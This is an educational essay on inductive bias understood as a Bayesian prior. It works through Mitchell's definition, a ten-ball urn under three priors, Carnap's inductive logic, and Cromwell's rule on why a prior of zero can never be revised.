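# Inductive bias as a Bayesian prior, and why a prior of zero cannot be revised

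## Priors, updating and inductive bias

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that a learner, whether a person or a computer program, brings to its data and uses to generalize from observed cases to unobserved ones. Bayesian probability theory treats beliefs as probabilities and learning as revising them by a rule. It represents the learner's assumptions as a prior, which is the set of probabilities the learner gives to the possible answers before seeing the evidence. The topic belongs to statistics, machine learning and the philosophy of science, and goes back to David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Under the Bayesian rule, evidence can raise a very small probability almost to certainty, but it cannot change a probability of exactly zero.

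### One white swan

Suppose the first swan a traveller ever sees is white. White is then the sensible guess for the next swan, but the next one could be black without contradiction. The first swan gives the guess some support at most, whereas the premises of a valid deduction guarantee its conclusion. Inductive logic tries to measure such support on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) likewise argues that deduction forces no relation between the data a program has seen and the data it has not, so every prediction rests on some assumed structure.

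If the traveller also assumes that all swans are the same colour, it follows with certainty that the next swan will be white, but that assumption did not come from observing the swan.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell built his account of learning on premises of this kind. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, used "bias" for any ground for choosing one generalization over another apart from its fit with the examples. His textbook, Mitchell (1997), has the exact version. The inductive bias of a learning algorithm L is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every target concept, every set of training examples D and every new case x,

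(B and D and x) logically entail L(x, D),

where L(x, D) is the classification that L gives to x after training on D. Every inductive program therefore has a deductive twin: a theorem prover that receives the same examples, plus B as an explicit premise, and returns the same answers.

The textbook's running example is about learning which days someone enjoys a sport. Each day is described by its sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast. The Candidate-Elimination algorithm considers only rules that are conjunctions, such as "sunny and a strong wind", and keeps every rule that fits the examples. After three enjoyable days and one bad one, six rules remain. All six require a sunny sky, warm air or both, and three of them also require a strong wind. All six classify a sunny, warm day with a strong wind as enjoyable, even if the examples never contained its combination of humidity,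 water and forecast. If the wind is light instead, only three of the rules classify the day as enjoyable, so the algorithm returns "don't know".

The confident answer depends on assuming that the true rule is a conjunction. Riddle's (1999) course notes state that without any such assumption, a learner has no rational basis for classifying anything it has not seen. Mitchell compares two other learners. A rote learner stores its examples and answers only when one of them recurs, so it needs no bias and never generalizes. Find-S keeps only the most specific rule that fits and classifies every day outside that rule as bad. Its bias is stronger, and it classifies the light-wind day as bad.

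### Updating on evidence

Bayesians represent degrees of belief as credences, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. The credences in a set of exclusive possibilities that cover every case must add up to 1. The rule for changing credences is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into steps. A person first lowers to zero the credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. Possibilities that survive keep their ratio, so if one was twice as credible as another before, it still is. The new credence in a hypothesis H is the old credence in H given the evidence E, which is P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero.

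The credence in H before the evidence is its prior, P(H), and the credence afterwards is its posterior, P(H | E). The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if H is true. People often confuse likelihood and posterior, and they can be far apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American mortality in the year 2000. Of about 275 million people, 2.4 million died, 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million were both. The probability that a random American died, given that he or she was that old, is 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. The probability that someone who died was that old is 1.36/2.4, or 0.57. Bayes' theorem turns one number into the other:

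P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

To compare two hypotheses, divide the theorem for one by the theorem for the other. The term P(E) cancels, and the odds form remains:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Yudkowsky (2016) gives a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3:1. After a positive result the odds are 3:4, and the probability of sickness is 3/7, about 43%. The ordinary form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The probability of being sick and testing positive is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the total probability of a positive result is 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42, and 0.18/0.42 = 3/7. If the disease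 is rarer, with one sick patient for every 99 healthy ones, the probability of sickness after the same positive result is just under 3%.

In the medical example, the likelihoods determine whether the credence rises or falls, but when the hypothesis concerns the next case in a series, the direction also depends on the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, and asks whether the next will be black. Among the possibilities in which the next raven is black, conditionalization deletes those that conflict with the hundred observations and scales up the rest. The credence that the next raven is black rises if the scaling adds more than the deletion removes. Under other coherent priors, it stays the same or falls. Bayesians disagree about which rules beyond coherence, if any, a prior should obey, a dispute known as the problem of the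 priors.

### Restriction and preference

Mitchell's description and the Bayesian one match in the example of the enjoyable days. With three kinds of sky and two values for each of the other attributes, there are 96 possible days and so 2⁹⁶ possible sets of enjoyable days, about 8 × 10²⁸. Conjunctions can express 973 of those sets. Suppose a Bayesian gives each of the 973 a prior of 1/973 and every other set a prior of zero. The four examples have likelihood 1 under a rule that fits them all and 0 under any other rule, so conditionalization gives each of the six rules that fit a probability of 1/6. The credence that the sunny, warm, windy day is enjoyable is then exactly 1. For the light-wind day, the credence is 1/2 and Candidate-Elimination returns "don't know".

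A bias of this sort, called a restriction bias, limits which hypotheses the learner can consider and corresponds to a prior of zero on the rest. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a program cannot learn a concept that its language cannot describe, and they proposed a framework for extending the language automatically. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the standard example of a model that fits straight lines when the truth is y = x². More data do not help, because even with unlimited points spread evenly between −1 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error is the flat line y = 1/3, which is wrong by 2/3 at both ends.

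A preference bias favours some hypotheses over others but rules none out, which corresponds to unequal, positive prior weights. Riddle contrasts Candidate-Elimination with ID3, a program that builds decision trees (branching series of questions about a case). ID3 can express any concept over the attributes, and its bias comes wholly from searching simple trees before complex ones.

Curve fitting shows mathematically how an inductive bias corresponds to a prior. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, allows polynomials up to the eighth degree but gives the coefficient of xᵏ a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with standard deviation αβᵏ and β below 1. Large coefficients on high powers are improbable but possible, and enough data can establish any eighth-degree curve. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, expresses the same preference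 without mentioning a prior. He minimizes the misfit to the data plus a penalty γᵏw² on each coefficient w, with γ above 1, so that coefficients on higher powers are penalized more. The negative logarithm of Griffiths's prior is, up to a constant, w²/(2α²β²ᵏ), which equals Wilson's penalty when γ = 1/β² and α² = 1/2. The curve that minimizes the misfit plus the penalties then has the highest posterior probability.

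Wilson thinks hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. His best evidence comes from networks for data with symmetries, such as molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate. A network with only a preference for the symmetry often did as well as one with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the symmetry in the data was approximate or absent.

The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses that it does not rule out. For a continuous quantity, a value can have probability zero without being ruled out. Someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible heads-rate of a coin, from 0 to 1, gives probability zero to each exact rate, including 0.5. For such quantities, the support is therefore the set of values whose every neighbourhood, however narrow, has positive probability. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic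 Perspective of Generalization*, define the support of a model as the range of datasets to which it gives a probability above zero. They use "inductive biases" only for the way probability spreads over that range, whereas Mitchell's definition also covers the limits of the range. A prior over hypotheses always yields a prior over datasets. The probability of a whole sequence of observations is the average of its probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the prior.

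A prior whose support leaves out the truth is misspecified, and more data can then make the learner's predictions worse. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes a learner that allows a coin only two heads-rates, 0.3 and 0.6, when the coin is fair. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds of 0.6 over 0.3 by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.7), or 8/7. After a hundred flips, half of them heads, the odds have grown nearly 800-fold. If the two rates began with equal weight, the learner's forecast for heads has moved from 0.45, which was off by 0.05, to close to 0.6, which is off by about 0.10, and the learner is almost certain that the rate is 0.6.

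### Where the match is loose

Many learning methods have no explicit prior, and for some of them the Bayesian description is an interpretation added afterwards, though it can be a good one. For example, *Decision Tree Induction Systems* (2013) explains pruning, which cuts branches off a decision tree, by an implicit prior in favour of simplicity.

The inductive bias of a neural network is harder to describe as a prior. Griffiths interprets the usual training methods as a uniform prior over the functions that a network's weights can express. That looks too simple, because many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) defines the prior of a function as the probability that randomly initialized weights produce it, so functions have unequal priors before training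 begins. Training also differs from conditionalization, because it adjusts a single set of weights step by step instead of reweighting all the hypotheses at once. The search procedure adds its own bias, which Gordon and desJardins call procedural to distinguish it from the representational bias that comes from the choice of hypotheses. A prior of zero is therefore an exact description of a function that the network's design cannot express. If the network could express a function but training never reaches it, a prior of zero is at best a summary of the network's behaviour.

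Ebtekar and colleagues point out that Bayesians state their inductive bias at the start, as a prior, while frequentists test hypotheses one after another without a prior and introduce bias each time they choose what to test next.

### Other things called bias

According to *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), the word "inductive" in "inductive bias" distinguishes Mitchell's sense of bias from other kinds. Two of those other kinds cause most of the confusion.

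Statistical bias is a systematic error of an estimator. For a learner that fits curves, Griffiths defines it as the true value at a point minus the learner's average prediction there over all the datasets it might have received. In a simulation, he drew 100 datasets of ten noisy points each from a quadratic curve and fitted three kinds of polynomial to each dataset. The straight lines had high bias but varied little between datasets, while the eighth-degree curves had low bias but varied widely. If the true curve had been a line, the straight-line learner would have had low statistical bias, but its inductive bias, a disposition to return straight lines, would have been the same.

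*Inductive Bias*, a short wiki entry by Yudkowsky, Dixon-Luinenburg and Nesov, points out that no conclusion would follow from any data without inductive bias. Cognitive bias, unlike inductive bias, is a systematic error of human judgement. For example, a doctor who hears that a test detects 90% of the sick commits the base-rate fallacy by concluding that a patient with a positive result is 90% likely to be sick, without considering how rare the disease is.

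An inductive bias can still be a bad one. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a Bayesian who gives some statement a prior of zero. If the statement is true, the Bayesian is absurdly stubborn, since no evidence can change the prior. If it is false, excluding it helps, because the Bayesian can assign more probability to statements that may be true. The definitions leave three questions that only worked cases can answer: how a prior affects the course of learning when the evidence is the same, how a prior of zero differs from a very small one, and what makes a bias good if the learner has to choose it before knowing what the world is like.

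## One urn, three priors, three ways of learning

An urn holds ten balls, each red or white. Someone draws them one at a time, at random, without putting any back. Before each draw, three onlookers state the probability that the next ball is red. All three see the same balls and update by conditionalization, but they start with different information about how the balls got into the urn.

- Under prior A, the urn contains exactly five red balls and five white ones.
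- Under prior B, a random number between 0 and 1, with no value favoured over another, served as the chance of red for every ball.
- Under prior C, a separate toss of a fair coin settled the colour of each ball.

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the example in April 2007 and developed it a few days later in *Priors as Mathematical Objects*. It builds on the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose *Probability Theory* has sections on the uniform prior and "the binomial monkey prior". In Yudkowsky's first version of prior C, a monkey fills the urn, and each ball has a 1/4 chance of being red. If a fair coin decides each ball's color instead, all three onlookers give red a probability of 1/2 on any given draw, as long as they are asked before any balls are drawn.

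Suppose the first three balls drawn are red. The onlooker with prior A knows that two of the seven remaining balls are red, and so gives the next red a probability of 2/7, or about 0.29. The onlooker with prior C still gives 1/2, because an independent coin toss decided each ball's color. The onlooker with prior B gives 4/5, which takes more steps to derive.

### The rule of succession

Let p be the unknown chance of red. At the start, the onlooker with prior B spreads credence evenly over the values of p, so the prior density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. A particular run of r reds and w whites has likelihood pʳ(1 − p)ʷ, and by Bayes' theorem the posterior density is proportional to that. If p were known, the next ball would be red with probability p. Since it is unknown, the forecast is the average of p under the posterior:

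P(next red) = ∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ʷ dp / ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ʷ dp,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The lower integral equals r! w! / (r + w + 1)!, and the upper one has the same form with r + 1 in place of r. Most of the factors cancel, which leaves

P(next red) = (r + 1) / (r + w + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* lists its two assumptions: each trial independently has the same unknown chance of success, and all values of that chance are equally probable beforehand. After three reds and no whites, the probability that the next draw is red is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5. The posterior density is 4p³, which puts 15/16 of the credence on chances above one half.

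Laplace made the rule notorious by applying it to the sunrise. He assumed that history began 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, ago and put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1 (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The rule is correct for someone whose information amounts only to prior B, but hardly anyone knows so little about the sun.

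Laplace's rule assumes an endless series of trials, but the urn runs out after ten. The Swiss mathematicians Prevost and L'Huilier worked out the finite case in 1799, as did the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1918. They assumed that every possible number of red balls was equally likely, so with ten balls each number from 0 to 10 has probability 1/11. If the urn holds j red balls, the probability of drawing three reds in a row is j(j − 1)(j − 2)/720. Averaged over the eleven possible contents, this is 1/4. The average for four reds in a row is 1/5, so the probability of a fourth red after three is (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5, the same as under Laplace's rule. The nineteenth-century historian Isaac Todhunter called the agreement "remarkable". Zabell shows that it arises because a uniform prior on the chance of red and a uniform prior on the number of red balls assign the same probability to any given sequence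 of draws from the urn, which makes them two descriptions of one prior.

### What the single-draw probability leaves out

If 1/2 were the whole of each onlooker's prior, the three could not come apart after seeing the same balls. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* accordingly denies that the 0.5 is a prior at all. One reader replied that it is a perfectly good prior probability for one draw, though not for the series of ten. Either way, the difference between the onlookers shows up as soon as they give probabilities to sequences. The probability that the first three balls are all red is

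- 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12 under A,
- 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 under B,
- 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 under C.

The same multiplication works for any sequence. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* does it for red, white, white, red, red under prior B, multiplying 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2 to get 1/60. Ten draws can come out in 1,024 ways, so a table of 1,024 probabilities fully describes how a learner forecasts them. A few facts show how different the tables for the three priors are.

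| | Prior A | Prior B | Prior C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single ball is red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First three balls are red | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Fourth is red, after three reds | 2/7 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| All ten balls are red | 0 | 1/11 | 1/1,024 |
| Colours alternate, starting with red | 1/252 | 1/2,772 | 1/1,024 |

Prior A puts all its probability on the 252 sequences with five balls of each colour and gives the other 772 zero. Prior B gives every sequence some probability but strongly favours lopsided ones. Under this prior, the probability that all ten balls are red reaches 4/11 after three reds, although for a very large urn it would still be close to zero. Prior C gives every sequence the same probability.

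In all three tables, a sequence's probability does not depend on the order of its colours. Such priors are called exchangeable. Zabell explains that any exchangeable prior is equivalent to a two-stage lottery, which first picks the number of red balls and then draws the balls in random order. Eleven probabilities, one for each possible number of red balls, therefore replace the 1,024 in the table. Under A, all the probability is on five red balls. Under B, it is spread evenly from zero to ten. Under C, it follows the bell-shaped binomial distribution, with 252/1,024 on five red balls and only 1/1,024 on ten.

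Whether drawing a red ball raises or lowers the probability that the next is red depends on V, the prior variance of the number of red balls. For an exchangeable prior on ten balls that gives each draw a 1/2 probability of being red, the probability of a second red after a first is 1/2 + (V − 2.5)/45. Under prior C, V is 2.5, so the first ball carries no information about the second. Under A, V is 0 and the probability falls to 4/9. Under B, V is 10 and it rises to 2/3.

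The inductive bias is in the prior over sequences, so two people can agree on the probability of each individual draw and still treat the same red ball as evidence for opposite conclusions.

### Mixing the three priors

A fourth onlooker does not know which story about the urn is true and gives each a credence of 1/3. The onlooker is therefore unsure both about the urn and about how to learn from it. Averaging the three tables of sequence probabilities, entry by entry, gives a single prior that represents both uncertainties.

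After three reds, the credences in the three stories are proportional to 1/12, 1/4 and 1/8, the probabilities they gave to what happened. That is a ratio of 2 : 6 : 3, so prior A now has weight 2/11, prior B has 6/11 and prior C has 3/11. The probability of another red is

2/11 × 2/7 + 6/11 × 4/5 + 3/11 × 1/2 = 481/770,

or about 0.62. The onlooker has begun to forecast like someone with prior B, because B gave the three reds the highest probability.

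Suppose instead that the onlooker gives B a weight of zero and splits the credence equally between A and C. After three reds, the weights of A and C are 2/5 and 3/5, and the probability of another red is 2/5 × 2/7 + 3/5 × 1/2 = 29/70, or about 0.41. If B describes the urn, the three reds should have raised the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, but they lowered it.

The next table follows both onlookers, and the three original ones, through a longer run of reds.

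| Reds drawn, no whites | A | B | C | A, B and C mixed | A and C mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 6 | excluded | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The sixth red ball refutes A. The onlooker who left out B is then certain of C and will keep giving red a probability of 1/2 for every remaining ball, even if all of them are red. Nothing signals the mistake, because prior C gives every sequence some probability and so the onlooker never sees anything the mixture had excluded. Giving B a prior of zero excluded an explanation of the sequence, and with it a way of learning.

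Leaving B out can make the prediction more accurate. If the urn holds five balls of each colour, the correct figure after three reds is 2/7, which is closer to 0.41 than to 0.62.

### Why someone with prior C never learns

Under prior C, the onlooker does learn something about the urn from three red draws, because the expected number of red balls among the original ten rises from 5 to 6.5. But the three drawn balls account for the whole increase, since 3.5 of the seven unseen balls are still expected to be red. Under prior B, by contrast, the expected number among the unseen seven rises to 5.6.

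The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same prior when he tried to build an inductive logic. His 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic* starts from what he calls state-descriptions, complete descriptions of a small world that specify whether each object has a given property. With no experience to go on, there seems to be no reason to think one state-description less probable than another, so it seems natural to weight them equally. Carnap thought Wittgenstein had this measure in mind in the *Tractatus*.

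He then showed that this measure prevents learning from experience. If the first hundred of 101 objects all have the property, only two state-descriptions fit the evidence, one in which the last object has the property and one in which it does not. The measure gives them equal weight, so the probability that the last object has the property is 1/2. It is still 1/2 if only fifty of the hundred have the property, or none. To adopt this measure, Carnap wrote, would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". A uniform prior over all functions from inputs to outputs fails for the same reason.

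Carnap's preferred measure first gives equal weight to each structure-description, which records how many objects have the property but not which ones. It then divides each structure-description's weight equally among the state-descriptions that fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a world of four objects, which has 16 state-descriptions and five structure-descriptions. The state-description in which all four objects have the property gets 1/5, and each of the six in which exactly two have it gets 1/30. The first measure gives every state-description 1/16. For an urn of ten balls, the preferred measure is prior B, and the first measure, under which draws don't change the prediction for the next ball, is prior C.

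Carnap's formula matches Laplace's rule when colour is the only thing that varies. The general formula is (s₁ + w)/(s + k), where s₁ of the s observed objects have the property, k is the number of basic kinds of object, and w is the number of those kinds that the property covers. If the balls also come in two sizes, there are four kinds. After three large red balls, the probability that the next is large and red is (3 + 1)/(3 + 4) = 4/7. Laplace's rule would still give 4/5, and before any draws it would give each of the four kinds a probability of 1/2, for an impossible total of 2. Carnap also rejects the simplest alternative, using the observed frequency as the forecast, because three reds out of three would then make the next red certain.

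Carnap does not claim that logic alone selects prior B over prior C. Each can be defended as evenhanded, since one treats all sequences equally and the other treats all proportions equally. He concedes that nothing in his definition justifies the choice, only its consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the preferred measure has an inductive bias towards a uniform world because it gives uniform state-descriptions extra weight at the start.

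Requiring that the order of the balls not matter is also not enough, since prior C meets that requirement too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this symmetry ensures that observing a red never lowers the probability that the next ball is red, but it doesn't ensure that the probability rises. Even the guarantee against lowering holds only if the series could go on for ever. In an urn of ten, the mixture of A and C treats every order alike and gives every sequence a positive probability, but a first red still lowers the probability of a second to 0.47.

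### Maximum entropy over what?

Yudkowsky summed up prior C by saying that a learner who starts from a maximum-entropy prior never learns anything. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its possibilities, and it is highest when they are all equally probable. When a forum user reposted the original article for discussion in 2011 (badger (2011), *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias*), a reader called Oscar Cunningham objected that he would call the uniform prior maximum-entropy, and that prior does change with evidence. He added that the monkey's prior did not have maximum entropy. Another reader, jsalvatier, suggested that Yudkowsky meant maximum entropy over the draws, not over the parameters of a model.

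We can answer the question with the urn example because we can calculate both entropies. We measure them in bits, so 1,024 equally probable sequences have an entropy of 10 bits.

| | Prior A | Prior B | Prior C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the 1,024 sequences | 7.98 | 8.45 | 10 |
| Entropy over the number of red balls | 0 | 3.46 | 2.71 |

Prior C has the most entropy over sequences, and prior B has the most over the number of red balls, so Yudkowsky's statement is true only of entropy over sequences. Maximizing entropy picks out a prior only once someone specifies which possibilities to treat evenly. *Invariant Equivocation* (2017) describes a similar dispute between two philosophers, Williamson and Masterton, who both select credences by maximizing entropy but disagree about what to maximize the entropy of.

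Cunningham was also right about the monkey. Someone who is certain that the chance of red is 1/4, and that the balls are independent, can learn nothing about the next ball from the earlier ones, so their forecast stays at 1/4 forever. The entropy over sequences is only 8.11 bits in this case, less than under prior B, so high entropy does not explain the failure to learn. The same failure occurs whatever chance they are certain of, and maximum entropy over sequences is the special case in which that chance is 1/2.

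Ten reds in a row would raise a learner's credence that the chance of red is above 0.99 only if the learner gave that hypothesis some credence to begin with. Prior C puts all the credence on a chance of exactly 1/2, so conditionalizing on the draws changes nothing. Yudkowsky's *Inductive prior* makes the same contrast with a coin. After thirty heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next head a probability of 31/32, while someone who considers all sequences equally probable still gives it 1/2.

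### In what sense priors do not update

When a reader commenting on the original article spoke of updating a prior, Yudkowsky replied that priors do not update. The probability for the next ball can change from draw to draw, but the table of 1,024 probabilities stays the same, and it already determines the forecast after every possible sequence of draws. To find the probability of red after two whites, *Priors as Mathematical Objects* adds up all the entries that begin white, white, red and divides by the sum of all those that begin white, white. Under prior B this is 1/12 divided by 1/3, or 1/4, which matches the rule of succession.

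The equal mixture is the more telling case because its averaged table already includes its owner's apparent change of method, which is to rely less on A and more on B as the draws proceed. The table gives three reds a probability of 11/72 and four reds 481/5,040, and dividing the second by the first gives the same 0.62 as before.

Several readers objected to this usage. One pointed out that almost the whole literature uses "updating a prior" to mean learning step by step, and another that statisticians would call the full table a model. The arithmetic is the same either way. After three reds, someone with prior B can take the posterior density 4p³ as a new prior for the remaining seven balls, and every later forecast will match the original table. The same distribution can therefore be the posterior for one batch of evidence and the prior for the next.

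Suppose someone starts with prior C, sees eight reds drawn, and decides that the ninth ball will probably be red too. Yudkowsky's usage makes it easier to see that this decision, though it may be sensible, is not conditionalization, which would have left the forecast at 1/2. Either the person has abandoned the rule, or they gave some credence to a story like B before the first draw.

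## A moon of green cheese: zero against one in a million

The onlooker who gave prior B no weight could never give it any later, however many red balls came out of the urn. The statistician Dennis Lindley warned against this mistake in *Making Decisions*, where he advised readers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". One in a million would be enough, but readers who assigned zero would remain unconvinced even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

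Lindley called this advice Cromwell's rule. The rule, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states it, is never to give a probability of 1 to anything that logic cannot show to be true, or 0 to anything that logic cannot show to be false. The name comes from a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote from Musselburgh to the General Assembly of the Scottish church on 3 August 1650, after his army had invaded Scotland. In the letter, reprinted in *Oliver Cromwell on Possibly Being Wrong*, he is confident that God will soon make his will plain to everyone. He complains that the ministers are hiding his army's papers from their own people, asks whether everything they say is infallibly agreeable to the word of God, and begs them to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

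### Why zero stays at zero

The proof takes two steps. Every case in which H and E are both true is a case in which H is true, so P(H and E) cannot be greater than P(H). If P(H) is 0, then P(H and E) is 0 as well. Conditionalization divides P(H and E) by P(E), and as long as P(E) is above zero, the result is

P(H | E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

This argument does not use the likelihood, so it holds however good the evidence is, whether E is a single sample or the combined results of every laboratory on Earth.

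A prior of 1 is just as permanent as a prior of 0. If P(H) = 1, the denial of H has probability 0, which cannot be revised, so P(H) stays at 1. According to Costa (2025) in *From Hume to Jaynes*, the philosopher Karl Popper held that giving any hypothesis a probability of 1 is irrational because it makes learning impossible.

Replacing a single prior with a range does not help. Some statisticians represent complete ignorance by letting the credence in H be anything from 0 to 1. They update every prior in the range separately and report the new range. But for any finite amount of evidence, some prior in the range is small enough to stay close to zero, so the lower end stays at 0. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) calls such ignorance "too sticky" and proposes a non-Bayesian way to update it.

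A credence that starts above zero can also fall to zero. The sixth red ball refuted prior A, and nothing the onlooker saw afterwards could have brought A back. That is correct if the ball was red. But if the ball was white and only looked red in poor light, the onlooker made a permanent mistake by conditionalizing on "the ball is red" instead of "the ball looks red". White balls sometimes look red in poor light, so conditionalizing on the second statement would have lowered the credence in A greatly without reducing it to zero.

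### Evidence that had probability zero

Sometimes the evidence itself has a probability of zero. Suppose someone gives zero probability to the moon being cheese and to fraud, and is certain that moon rock never tests as cheese. If a sample then tests as cheese, conditionalization requires dividing 0 by 0. An onlooker who held only prior A would be in this position at the sixth red ball, which is why the urn table has "excluded" there instead of a number.

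Reaching 0/0 is arguably the better way to fail, because the person then knows that one of the assumptions must be dropped, though conditionalization doesn't show which one. A person who gives cheese a probability of zero, but allows that rock might occasionally test as cheese, will keep reaching coherent but wrong answers for as long as the samples arrive. Repairing the assumptions and reopening a hypothesis with a probability of zero both require some method other than conditionalization.

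### One in a million

With Lindley's prior of one in a million, the odds on cheese start at 1 to 999,999. Suppose each sample is ten times as likely if the moon is cheese as if it is rock, whatever the earlier samples were like. Each sample then multiplies the odds by ten. After six samples they are 1,000,000 to 999,999, or almost exactly even, and after nine they are about 1,000 to 1, a probability of 0.999.

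Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the posterior odds is the logarithm of the prior odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, call the second term the weight of evidence and trace its properties to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. E. T. Jaynes measured both terms in decibels, which are ten times the base-ten logarithm. Even odds are 0 decibels, one in a million is −60, and each sample of cheese adds 10. A much smaller prior therefore needs little extra evidence. To reach even odds, a prior of one in a trillion needs only six more samples than a prior of one in a million, and a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ needs a hundred in total.

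A probability of zero has no finite position on the logarithmic scale, because its logarithm is minus infinity. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point with odds, since multiplying odds of 0 : 1 by any finite likelihood ratio still gives 0 : 1. Likewise, finitely many observations cannot reduce a positive prior to exactly zero unless one of them was impossible under the hypothesis.

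Giving green cheese a prior of one in a million, as Lindley suggests, lowers the credence in rock by only one part in a million, and the astronauts then need only a handful of samples to change someone's mind. It is harder to say whether anyone can give every possibility a nonzero prior at once, since there may be too many of them.

### When fraud explains the samples too

In practice, six samples would persuade hardly anyone that the moon is cheese. People would suspect the astronauts. Give fraud a prior of one in a thousand, and suppose that fraudsters would produce cheese samples just as readily as a cheese moon would. Each sample then raises cheese and fraud by the same factor relative to honest rock, so the ratio of cheese to fraud stays at 1 to 1,000. Once the samples have all but eliminated honest rock, cheese and fraud share the whole credence in that ratio. The ceiling for cheese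 is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001.

| Samples | Cheese, fraud ignored | Cheese, prior of zero | Cheese, fraud allowed | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The person who allows for fraud becomes nearly a thousand times more confident in cheese over the early samples, but samples after the sixth barely change that credence. Someone who began observing this person only then could easily mistake the small prior for a prior of zero.

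### Gloria Stewart's 37,100 guesses

Jaynes analysed a real case of this kind in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the fifth chapter of *Probability Theory*. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, and his former student Frederick Bateman tested a woman named Gloria Stewart for telepathy. She guessed which of five cards another person was looking at. Chance alone would give an expected 7,420 correct guesses out of 37,100, or 20%, with a standard deviation of 77. In the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes reports that she was right 9,410 times, or 25.36% of the time, which is 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

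Jaynes compared pure chance with the hypothesis that Stewart's telepathy gave her a 25.36% success rate. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

37,100 × [0.2536 ln(0.2536/0.2) + 0.7464 ln(0.7464/0.8)] ≈ 314,

so the data favour telepathy by about 10¹³⁶ to 1, or more than 1,360 decibels. (The usual bell-curve approximation is unreliable so far from the mean, and would have exaggerated the ratio by a further factor of over a hundred million.) Jaynes put his own prior for extrasensory perception at −100 decibels, or one in ten billion. At Stewart's average rate, about 2,700 guesses would have cancelled that. A researcher who did not think telepathy especially improbable would finish with a probability that begins with over a hundred nines.

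Jaynes did not believe it, and he denied that this was because he had ruled telepathy out in advance. His objection was that the calculation allows only two explanations. He could think of many more: errors in the records, a small mirror that nobody noticed, a habit of leaving out Stewart's bad days, deliberate falsification of the whole experiment. He called all of these deception, whether or not anybody meant to deceive. Suppose there are k such hypotheses, D₁ to Dₖ, and each would produce the reported data about as easily as telepathy, T. Chance then drops out of the calculation, and the posterior probability of telepathy is

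P(T) / [P(T) + P(D₁) + … + P(Dₖ)].

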